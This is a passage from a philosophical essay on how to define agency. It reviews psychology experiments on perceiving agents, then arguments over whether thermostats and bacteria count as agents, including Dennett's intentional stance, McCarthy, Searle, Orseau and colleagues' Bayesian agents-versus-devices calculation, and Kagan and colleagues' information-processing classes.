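Heider and Simmel described the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film of about two and a half minutes by photographing a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut out of cardboard, and moving them slightly between frames. The only other thing in the film is a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The two triangles collide several times while the disc moves into the rectangle. The large triangle then follows the disc around inside until the disc gets out. At the end the two smaller shapes leave the screen, and the large triangle strikes the rectangle until it breaks.

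Heider and Simmel showed the film to three groups of undergraduate women. They told the 34 women in the first group only to "write down what happened in the picture". All but one described the shapes as animate beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The other woman wrote about a triangle entering a rectangle, but she was calling the triangle "he" by the end.

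Heider and Simmel told the 36 members of the second group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and all of them did. Their answers show how closely people agree on the details once they see the shapes as persons, but not whether people see them that way spontaneously. When asked what kind of person the large triangle was, 35 used a word such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Thirty-three said the disc went into the house because it was frightened or wanted protection. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman.

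The 44 people in the third group received similar instructions but watched the film backwards. All except two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman took the large triangle for a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill, and another took it for a father quarrelling with his wife about their child. People who agree that something is an agent may therefore disagree completely about what it is trying to do.

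Heider and Simmel also tried to work out which movements produced these impressions. Every viewer saw the triangle push the door open, even though the two move together in contact and nothing in that moment shows which is pushing which. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the rest of the film, where the shapes often move by themselves and the door never does. They predicted that if the door had moved by itself and the triangle had not, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle, but they did not make that film.

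According to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, later researchers replicated the main result with adults and children. But *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers have kept using the original film, so some of their findings may be specific to it.

Heider and Simmel's film is good evidence that movement alone can easily give an impression of agency, since nearly everyone who watched it described pieces of cardboard as people. It is much weaker evidence about the considered judgements that philosophers use when they test a definition on cases, so it does little to show that intuitions about agency are unreliable. Heider and Simmel asked what happened in a film, and someone can say that Pinocchio wants to be a real boy without believing that a drawing wants anything. The viewers would presumably have said that the triangle was not really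 angry.

### Things that move by themselves

Infants are useful here because they have not yet learned how to follow a story on a screen. They cannot describe what they see, so psychologists usually measure where they look. The most common method relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016). Researchers have used such methods to study three cues in particular: movement without an outside push, responses to other people's behaviour, and efficient pursuit of a goal.

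Babies notice the first of these very early. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that newborns a few days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. By about five months, infants also expect self-propelled objects to behave differently from inert ones. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, gave infants of 5 to 6.5 months evidence that a box was either inert or self-propelled. The infants were surprised when the inert box reversed direction on its own, but not when the self-propelled box did.

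An infant can recognise that a box moves itself without thinking that it has a goal. To test whether infants attribute goals, researchers often use a method that the psychologist Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. Infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lose interest, and the experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. Woodward found that infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the first toy in its new place. They seemed to expect the hand to go for the same toy. When she replaced the hand with a rod or a mechanical claw, they showed no such expectation.

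Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon adapted this method in 2005 for a self-propelled box, and infants of about five months looked longer when the box approached the other object. So infants seem to attribute goals even to a box with no face or limbs. However, infants did not look longer if the box had only one object to approach at first, which suggests that they needed to see something like a choice before attributing a goal.

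Other studies found that self-propulsion alone was not enough for infants to attribute a goal. *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes one in which infants of 6.5 months attributed a goal to a person and to a humanoid robot, but not to a box that moved by itself. Gergely Csibra later found that infants did attribute a goal to a box that sometimes went round an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Infants also don't seem to think of every self-moving thing as an animal. According to *There's something inside*, they show no surprise when a plain self-propelled box turns out to be hollow, unless they have seen a person interact with it socially.

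*Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several studies to support the stronger conclusion that simple self-initiated movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to attribute goal-directed agency. It adds that researchers have paid little attention to this evidence because most of it comes from control conditions.

### A furry object that answers back

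The classic study of responsiveness, *Whose gaze will infants follow?* (Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, 1998), tested 83 infants aged 12 months. It used a dog-sized object covered in fake brown fur, with no recognisable body parts. Some infants saw the object with eyes, a nose and ears, and others saw it without. For some it beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For the rest it beeped and flashed just as often, but at times unrelated to what they did. A fifth group instead faced an adult stranger who responded to them.

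After a minute the person or object turned 45 degrees to one side, and the researchers recorded which way the infant looked. The score was the number of looks in the direction of the turn minus the number in the opposite direction. A score above zero means that infants tended to follow the "gaze" of the person or object.

Johnson's *The Attribution of Intentionality to Novel Objects* (1997) reports a version for adults. Johnson showed the furry object to 53 students. An assistant talked to it, since the students were unlikely to do so themselves. Johnson then asked the students to describe and explain what they had seen, and counted those who used mental terms, such as saying that the object "wanted to talk".

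| What the participants faced | Infants' average score | Adults who used mental terms |
|---|---|---|
| Person who responded | 1.62 | Not tested |
| Object with a face that responded | 1.54 | 67% |
| Object without a face that responded | 1.35 | 77% |
| Object with a face that did not respond | 1.18 | 83% |
| Object with neither | −0.46 | 6% |

The first four infant scores differ reliably from zero, but the last does not. Either a face or a well-timed response was therefore enough to produce the effect, and having both made no reliable difference to the infants. The object turned by itself in every condition, including the last, so self-propulsion alone did not produce the effect. The differences between the three higher adult percentages mean little because each comes from only 12 or 13 people.

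Johnson and colleagues think that infants use faces and responses as evidence that something has a mind. They admit that the results don't settle this, because infants might have learned only to look where responsive things turn. Both explanations count against using intuition as a test for agency. Infants looked where an object turned even when it didn't respond to them, as long as it had a felt nose and two holes for eyes, and most adults described that object in mental terms.

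### The shortest way to a goal

The third cue, efficiency, is harder to fake. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), describes an experiment in which infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then removed the barrier. In some trials the small circle jumped as before, and in others it went straight to the large one. The infants were less interested in the straight path than in the familiar jump, as if they had expected the circle to take the shortest available route. If they had merely remembered the movement, the straight path should have interested them more, because it was new.

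A control group saw the same jumps, but with the barrier behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. The circle still moved by itself and reacted to the other circle, yet these infants showed no expectation about what it would do next. Biro and colleagues conclude that infants attribute goals by judging whether an action would be an efficient way to reach some end, given what stands in the way, rather than by checking for particular features.

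In a further experiment, 42 infants aged 12 months watched one ball knock another into motion. The second ball flew over a barrier and landed beside a target. The barrier's height varied, and the ball always flew just high enough to clear it. When the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer at the earlier curved flight than at a straight path. They had apparently attributed a goal to a ball that clearly did not move under its own power.

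In a second experiment, with 83 infants, the ball rolled straight towards its target, as it would if it had a goal or had been pushed. Half of the infants saw it start the moment another ball touched it. The others saw it start half a second later, as if by itself. Only those who saw the delay later looked longest at a pointless hop over empty space. Self-propulsion therefore seems to make infants more ready to see a goal in ambiguous movement. But the infants who saw the delay were no more surprised when the ball bumped into a new barrier than when it jumped over it, although bumping would have kept it from its target.

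Biro and colleagues suggest that the infants had two possible goals in mind, reaching the target and getting away from the ball that had touched it. As evidence, they report a strong correlation between how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump and how much longer it looked at the hop than at the bump. But both differences include the infant's looking time for the hop, so they would tend to be correlated whatever the infants were thinking.

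The basic finding that infants expect efficient action has held up better. In a control experiment for *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour than when it went straight to its goal. The data were more than 300 times as likely under the hypothesis that infants expect efficiency as under the alternative.

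### Agency without experience

When asked about other minds, adults seem to distinguish two things that the phrase "having a mind" covers. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner collected 2,399 completed surveys through a website. In each survey, a respondent compared 13 characters on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, by judging all 78 possible pairs on a five-point scale. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) lists seven human characters: a fetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others included a robot and God.

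Gray and colleagues combined the answers into a score for each character on each capacity, and found that two dimensions accounted for most of the differences. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* reports that the first, "experience", included hunger, fear, pain and joy. The second, "agency", covered self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Ordinary adults scored high on both. God scored high on agency and close to zero on experience, while the infant scored far higher on experience than on agency.

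This suggests that people do not require an agent to feel anything. But the survey is of limited help in judging whether a definition of agency fits intuition, because respondents never judged whether anything was an agent. The researchers used "agency" as a name for a group of capacities, and that group is far more demanding than anything in the infant studies. It includes morality, for example, and a circle that takes the shortest route to a target has shown no sign of that.

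As in Beisbart and Reuter's experiments on life, the averages may also hide disagreement. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) believe that perceptions of a single entity's mind can "vary tremendously" between people, and give fetuses and the computer Watson as ambiguous cases. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) think it is premature to conclude that people divide mental life into experience and agency, because the two dimensions may instead describe how people tell characters apart. The survey also predates today's conversational AI systems, so its result for a robot is weak evidence of how people see those systems.

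### Why do people agree at all?

These studies suggest that people's intuitions about agency respond to cues such as faces, timing and movement, which usually indicate an animal but can also come from objects made of cardboard and fake fur. If so, a definition of agency is no worse for excluding Heider and Simmel's triangles, even though viewers saw them as agents. A definition that matched every intuition would merely describe human perception.

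John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, draws a more hopeful lesson in *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* Several unrelated lineages of animals have evolved into crabs, so biologists need to explain the crabs' similarity rather than their differences. Wentworth applies the same reasoning to agency. He accepts Dennett's view that to call something an agent is to adopt a way of modelling it, which explains why people sometimes disagree. But he thinks we still need to explain why they agree as much as they do ("Humans yes, rocks no"). They also tend to agree about which arguments count for or against treating something as an agent.

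Wentworth proposes that the world contains some structure that people recognise as agency because recognising it helps them with many different goals. He leaves open what the structure is. If he is right, matching intuition and drawing useful distinctions are less opposed than they seem, since people's intuitions would already reflect what is useful to them.

One commenter on the essay objected to calling agency subjective. People once disagreed about whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, and there was a right answer, whereas whether something is "hot" depends on the body that touches it. The commenter thinks agents are more like oranges than like "hot", because an orange exists however anyone thinks about it. The disagreement with Wentworth is fairly small, since he also believes there is a real structure behind the judgements.

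The commenter's example of such a structure is that agents take in order from their surroundings and use it for "the order they care about". This doesn't help much, because a candle flame does much the same, and the words "care about" exclude it only if we assume we already know what an agent is. The commenter's more promising suggestion is that "agency" may divide into several concepts, and that borderline cases may have some of these components but not others. The infant studies fit this well, because self-propulsion, responsiveness and efficiency can each occur without the others.

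Agreement is weaker evidence than Wentworth's comparison with crabs suggests. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, though its size doesn't change, because people have similar visual systems. People may likewise agree about agents because they are born with a similar sensitivity to faces and movement. Humans and rocks are also easy cases, and rival definitions differ mainly over unclear ones, as Machery noted of definitions of life. To learn how much people agree about agency, researchers would have to ask about thermostats, bacteria and companies.

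Wentworth warns that how much people agree is an empirical question, and that they might agree only a little, as he suspects is the case for "consciousness". He also advises researchers to ask people for examples instead of definitions, because people are bad at describing how they use words.

Wentworth could reply that a shared sensitivity to cues needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that the cues usually indicate something real. Biro and colleagues describe a walker who sees what looks like a piece of branch on a tree. The object drops, hurries round the trunk and disappears into a hole, and the walker at once decides that it was an animal. People can guess quickly from appearance, then revise the guess when they see how the thing behaves. On this account, intuitions are fairly reliable about animals, because their appearance and behaviour normally go together. They are least reliable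 about unfamiliar systems that look like agents but don't behave like them, or the reverse, and those are the systems over which definitions of agency disagree. This is a problem for anyone who uses intuitions to test definitions, as Adam Shimi and colleagues did with definitions of goal-directedness.

An experiment could separate the two views by varying surface cues and goal-directed behaviour independently. Some participants would see an object that has a face but moves aimlessly, and others would see a faceless object that reaches the same end by whatever route is open. Existing results conflict. In one study, infants followed a face that did not respond to them, but in another they attributed no goal to a circle that jumped for no reason. The results are hard to compare because the first study measured where the infants looked and the second measured how long they looked. Adults could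 also judge whether each object is an agent before and after learning how it works. If they continued to call the aimless object with a face an agent, that would favour the view that intuitions respond to surface cues. If people from different cultures instead settled on the faceless object, that would support Wentworth's view, especially if treating it as an agent also helped them predict what it would do next.

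## The thermostat: when calling something an agent helps to predict it

A thermostat has no face and never moves, so it has almost none of the features that make infants and adults see something as an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists argue about it because a plain description of what it does can make it sound like an agent. It detects that the room is too cold and turns on the heating to warm it. Anyone who defines agents as things we can usefully treat as having beliefs and desires has to decide whether a thermostat counts.

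### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, the design stance fails and only the physical stance will help.

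The intentional stance treats the thing being predicted as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants, given those beliefs. A chess player who knows nothing about a computer's program can still predict that the computer will not take a knight if doing so would later lose it a rook.

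Dennett claims that anything is a true believer if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour this way, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He is defining belief, but since the strategy is to treat something as a rational agent, the same test can also define agency.

The test would be useless if everything passed it. Dennett considers the lectern in front of him, which one could describe as believing it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. From this description, we would correctly predict that the lectern will stay put. Dennett excludes it because we already knew it would do nothing and made up the beliefs to match, so describing it this way gave us no new predictions.

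A thermostat only just counts as an agent if the test is whether calling it one helps to predict it. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough, but an engineer can predict the same thing from the mechanism. The beliefs also have very little content. Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then removes most of their content, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of boilers. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

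Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that recognises shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do, until its internal states could hardly be about anything but the temperature of this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation begins on the scale from the simple thermostat at the bottom to people at the top.

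The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the case of Martians who could predict every particle on Wall Street, and so needed the intentional stance for us no more than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. We would then seem to have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs. Dennett replies that anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Martians who predicted each movement without seeing what the movements had in common would miss a real pattern.

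This reply works better for stockbrokers than for thermostats. An engineer who knows that a thermostat's switch closes below 18 degrees does not seem to have missed any pattern in its behavior. Dennett says the strategy works on a thermostat because somebody designed it to be easy to understand this way. One later approach is to look for agency in the thermostat and its designer together.

### Legitimate descriptions and useful ones

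According to John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Ascribing the belief is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. This is most useful for machines we understand very little, although it is most straightforward for those we understand completely.

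In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy uses a thermostat as a straightforward example. It turns the heating on when the room is one degree too cold, turns it off when the room is one degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes only three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs or goals to thermostats to study them, and that he does so partly to provoke. He prefers to ascribe the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for what a system does. He therefore ascribes none to a stone, and he finds it hard to ascribe any to cars, although cars are more complex than thermostats.

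He applies this vocabulary to the heating in his house. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; one of the controllers had "tried" to turn off the water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. The story is weak evidence that the vocabulary is useful, because a plumber could have drawn the same distinction by talking about faulty sensors and valves.

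His time-sharing system is a better example. Such a program divides one computer among many users, and different people may have altered it over many years. If it won't run someone's program, a repairer can ask whether it believes the user has just had a turn, or that the user's quota has run out. The repairer can often test these guesses without knowing much about how the system works.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham later applied the same distinction to a light switch. We can coherently describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. Shoham thought this gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical description. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point about a pocket calculator in their artificial intelligence textbook. Saying that it chooses to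 display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =" would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

Following McCarthy's distinction, a definition of agency could include anything we can coherently describe as an agent, or only things it is useful to describe that way. The first definition includes the light switch and excludes very little. Under the second, a thermostat might be an agent to a householder who has never opened it but not to the engineer who built it. Dennett would find it intolerable for something to be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. This is not a problem for Russell and Norvig, because they offer a way to analyse systems, not a list of agents.

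### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle rejected McCarthy's claim about thermostats. In 1980 he argued that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, among them that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. A theory that implies thermostats have beliefs is therefore false, in his view. He thought we say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature only because our tools serve our purposes, which makes it natural to describe them metaphorically as having mental states like ours.

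Searle relies here only on the standard of fit, and he says openly that he is asserting the point without arguing for it. Most people probably agree with him, but the thermostat is as disputed a case as the virus, so their agreement gives McCarthy no reason to change his mind.

Searle's other argument appeals to usefulness rather than intuition. He says a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and that it can't if beliefs are everywhere. But Searle exaggerates McCarthy's claim. He supposes that telephones and light switches would have beliefs too, whereas McCarthy attributed beliefs only to most machines that can solve problems. And a theory that attributes three beliefs to a thermostat and an enormous number to a person still leaves many differences between them to explain.

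*True Believers*, published the following year, doesn't mention Searle but replies to objections of this kind. Dennett thinks that trying to separate things that really have beliefs from things we merely treat as if they did would go on forever unless somebody ended it by decree. He also argues that the same principles apply to thermostats and people. The thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is attached to that boiler. When you believe that the boiler is on, nothing in your head distinguishes your boiler from its exact double on an exact copy of the Earth. Your belief is about the one in your cellar because of where you are. Dennett accepts that the difference in degree between you and the thermostat is so great that understanding the thermostat tells us little about how a person works.

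The lack of an exact moment when beliefs appear doesn't prove that thermostats have them, just as the lack of an exact moment when night falls doesn't prove that it is dark at noon. Searle could accept every step of Dennett's story and still insist that there were no beliefs at the start. Dennett's best reply is that once we know what a thermostat can do, asking whether its beliefs are real won't help us predict anything more. That will satisfy people who judge a theory of belief by what it predicts, but Searle has no reason to accept it, because he judges a theory by whether it describes what he has when he understands something.

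### A calculation: agents and devices

Dennett gives no way to measure how much the intentional stance helps. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses this by computing the probability that a system is an agent, given only its inputs and outputs.

The observer compares device hypotheses with agent hypotheses. A device hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output, given the history of inputs and outputs so far. An agent hypothesis consists of a model of the environment and a goal, expressed as a utility function that scores each history. The agent is expected to choose the action with the highest expected total score, with later scores counting for less. Since real agents make mistakes, the hypothesis gives the best action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the others.

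A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws give its curved path directly, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve. The program AlphaGo is better described as an agent. Its policy network can play Go at a high level by reacting to the board without looking ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is still much shorter than a mechanical description, which would be a very long list of numbers. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" between device and agent, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting".

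To compare hypotheses, the observer gives each one a weight in advance. The ideal weight for a device, if computing power were no object, is 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest treating goals in the same way. Let D be the probability that the device hypotheses, averaged by weight, give to the outputs the observer has seen, and let A be the same for the agent hypotheses. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

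P(agent | history) = A / (A + D)

Suppose the shortest agent description of a thermostat takes 20 bits, the shortest device description takes 22, and both predict its outputs perfectly. If we ignore all longer descriptions, the weights are 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻²². The odds that the thermostat is an agent are therefore 2², or 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

Now suppose we describe the same thermostat in a language with a very short expression for "switch on when x falls below y". The agent description still takes 20 bits, but the device description takes only 17. The odds are now 8 to 1 that the thermostat is a device, so the probability that it is an agent falls to about 0.11, even though the thermostat hasn't changed.

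Watching the thermostat for longer would not help. Orseau and colleagues point out that the influence of the initial weights quickly fades as evidence comes in, but this happens only when the hypotheses predict different things. If both descriptions always predict the same output, each new observation changes A and D by the same factor, so the odds stay the same.

The observer would need a situation where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. For example, the heater might fail and the system might open the blinds to let in the sun. If each of five such observations were twice as probable under the agent description as under the device description, the odds would shift by a factor of 2⁵, from 8 to 1 against agency to 4 to 1 in favour. An ordinary thermostat never does anything like this, so whether it counts as an agent depends entirely on the choice of language.

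### Results in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device hypothesis can use only two facts, the triangle's last move and what is in the cell ahead. These facts define 24 possible situations, and the hypothesis assigns a probability to each of the four moves in each situation. Under an agent hypothesis, the triangle wants to reach a particular balloon and knows the map. The four balloons have equal weight, so counting bits is unnecessary.

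The researchers averaged over all the probabilities a device might have and all the error rates an agent might have. Both averages give consistent behaviour a higher probability. If the triangle is in the same situation ten times and always makes the same move, the average over device probabilities gives that run a probability of 1 in 286, compared with about 1 in a million for blind guessing. If the triangle makes the only best move towards a balloon at each of 36 steps, the average over error rates gives that run a probability of 1 in 37.

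The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what the triangle did. A lower number means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
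| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changed its target on the way, with one fixed goal assumed | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| The same path, with changes of goal allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The straight path gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent, while the wasteful path gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The wasteful path gives higher odds because a simple rule can imitate a short, direct walk much more easily than a long trip to a balloon that is hard to reach. The probability measures how strong the evidence for a goal is, not how well the system pursues it.

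Another limit of Orseau and colleagues' calculation is that it assumes everything is either an agent or a device. For the random path, they report a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device. But giving each possible move a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.63, better than either the agent or the device hypotheses. The 0.92 therefore means only that the device hypotheses predicted the path slightly better than the agent hypotheses did.

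In two of the other cases, the verdict depended on which hypotheses the researchers had included. They concede that it is tempting to say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think it no longer seems that way once we see that the rule "turn right at a wall" describes it. However, the only goals they allowed were balloons, so they never compared that rule with the goal of avoiding walls.

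The triangle that changed its target is an even clearer case. When each agent hypothesis had a single fixed goal, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. The odds switched to about 700 trillion to one in favor of an agent, for the same path, when the goal could change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t.

### Is it a defect that the verdict is relative?

Orseau and colleagues subtitled their work "A Relative Definition of Agency" because, they say, the result depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. One such choice is the programming language used to measure the length of a description. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another with the help of a translator, so the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most the length of the translator. That difference is small compared with a description of a million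 bits, but it can easily determine whether a thermostat counts as an agent.

Measuring length in bits also creates a problem by limiting the odds in favour of agency. Any agent description becomes a device description if you add an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. If the interpreter took 10 bits, which is unrealistically few, the odds could never exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, whatever the system did.

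To weaken this effect, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But this penalty doesn't count the planning in the agent hypotheses, so everything may then look like an agent. They propose to compensate, for example by giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2 to the power −2ℓ. In the thermostat example, the agent description would then count as 40 bits instead of 20. If the device description still counted as 22, the odds would be 262,144 to 1 against agency.

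The only reason they give for doubling the penalty is that it offsets the free planning. They want a definition that does not label everything an agent, so they adjust the weights until it doesn't. This makes a definition that otherwise rests on prediction depend partly on fit with intuition. They also say it would be informative to compare their results with human judgements, which they had not done.

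An engineer deciding how to model a machine can accept a relative answer, because she wants to know which description is simpler in the terms she already works in. Two people who agree on a language, a set of hypotheses and a record of behaviour will calculate the same number, so the answer is not a matter of taste. In court, this relativity would be a serious defect, because each side could hire an expert whose preferred language gave the answer that side wanted.

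### Excluding the thermostat by looking inside it

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object to relative definitions in principle. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they argue that if agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, it is a property of a perspective and not an objective feature of a system. They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they process information.

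- Class I systems have no memory. The output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise, so anyone who knows the factor can work back from the output to the input.
- Class II systems change the input in a way that cannot be reversed. They may have a memory, but they always follow the same rule.
- Class III systems follow a rule that itself changes as a result of what the system has done.

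They write the simplest Class III system as a pair of equations, in which I is the input, R the output, T the rule, ε the noise and G the way in which the rule changes:

R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t)

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))

Under this proposal, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them have to be. Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat, a memristor and a modified memristor. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current, and the modified one also adjusts its sensitivity based on its recent activity. They fed each simulated system a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The thermostat's points fell on two straight lines. The memristor kept tracing the same loop, while the modified memristor's loop slowly drifted as its response changed.

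They first appeal to intuition to argue that a thermostat is not an agent, writing that most people "would not want to conclude that a thermostat is a true agent". They may be right, but they cite no evidence of what most people think. They add that a thermostat merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternative possibilities. This would be a good reason for their requirement if Class III systems could evaluate alternatives, but the modified memristor meets the requirement even though it only adjusts its sensitivity and, like the thermostat, cannot evaluate alternatives.

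They also argue that behaviour can mislead. The best poker player may lose a game because of bad cards, but would probably have won with different ones. This example shows that one game is too little evidence, but not that we need to look inside the player, since watching more games would also reveal who plays best.

The thermostat's place in this classification is also unclear. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, under Class II. Knowing that the heating is on is not enough to work out a room's exact temperature, so even a simple thermostat does not fit their description of Class I. McCarthy's thermostat also has a memory, because within its two-degree band the heating stays on or off depending on which limit the temperature reached last. The thermostat in Kagan and colleagues' simulation switches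 on a timer regardless of its input, so it does not control anything. Even if these points were corrected, an ordinary thermostat would be in Class II at most, and so would not be an agent.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is a more serious problem. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because its resistance changes while the equation governing that change stays the same. But fixed equations also govern how the modified memristor's sensitivity changes. If we count the sensitivity as part of the device's state, the whole device follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Whether something is part of the state or part of the rule seems to depend on how we describe the device. The classes were meant to avoid this kind of dependence.

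The two approaches also disagree about AlphaGo's policy network. If its weights are fixed during play, it follows an unchanging rule, so it apparently fails Kagan and colleagues' requirement for agency. Orseau and colleagues see strong reason to describe it as an agent. Assuming that it is trying to win makes its next move easier to predict, though its class in Kagan and colleagues' scheme is more useful for judging whether it will respond differently after a hundred games. Kagan and colleagues hope to use their classes to compare living neural cultures with electronic systems. The classes might well help, but they would work equally well without the word "agency". Kagan and colleagues seem to have made adaptivity a requirement for agency largely because it excludes the thermostat.

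The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued for excluding thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) says that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires can be worthwhile even when a chemical explanation is more precise, because it can group episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal always waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth when it detects a certain chemical in the water, that rule fully explains the behaviour, and we don't need to mention what the animal wants. Another animal might seek food in many different ways, in response to many different signs. These episodes are united by the fact that each time the animal can do something to get food, it does it. Bennett calls this the "unity condition" and thinks we should speak of beliefs and desires only when something meets it.

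Calling a thermostat an agent doesn't help to predict it, because one rule linking temperature to heating covers everything it does. The rule "it switches on when the room is cold" describes every thermostat, however it is built. McCarthy's three beliefs also describe them all, so they add nothing to the rule. Orseau and colleagues' calculation has a similar effect, since a single goal can be much shorter to state than a long list of triggers.

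Bennett suggests that people may be certain about thermostats because they sense that nothing in the facts meets this condition. His requirement therefore gives the answer people expect, but he derives it from the purpose of explanations by belief and desire. It can also give answers people don't expect, because he says it has nothing to do with the difference between animals and machines. If Dennett's improved thermostat bought fuel, checked the weather stripping and did whatever else would keep the room warm, and no simpler rule explained all this behavior, Bennett would have to accept that it had beliefs and desires.

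## The bacterium: definitions of agency made for biology

When *Escherichia coli* are in water with more sugar at one end, many of the cells gather near the sugar, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. Each cell swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles on the spot and swims off in a random new direction. As it swims, its receptors detect whether the sugar concentration is rising. If it is, the cell tumbles later, so it swims for longer towards the sugar than away from it.

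Described like this, the bacterium hardly seems more of an agent than a thermostat. The rule "tumble less while the sugar is increasing" covers nearly everything it does here, so Bennett's unity condition gives us no reason to credit it with beliefs and desires. Yet many people who don't count the thermostat as an agent do count the bacterium, for reasons that have little to do with prediction. A bacterium that fails to find food can no longer replace its own parts and eventually dies, whereas a thermostat isn't harmed by failing to heat the room. According to Thompson (2012), bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them, and more of it is better for them than less.

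### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

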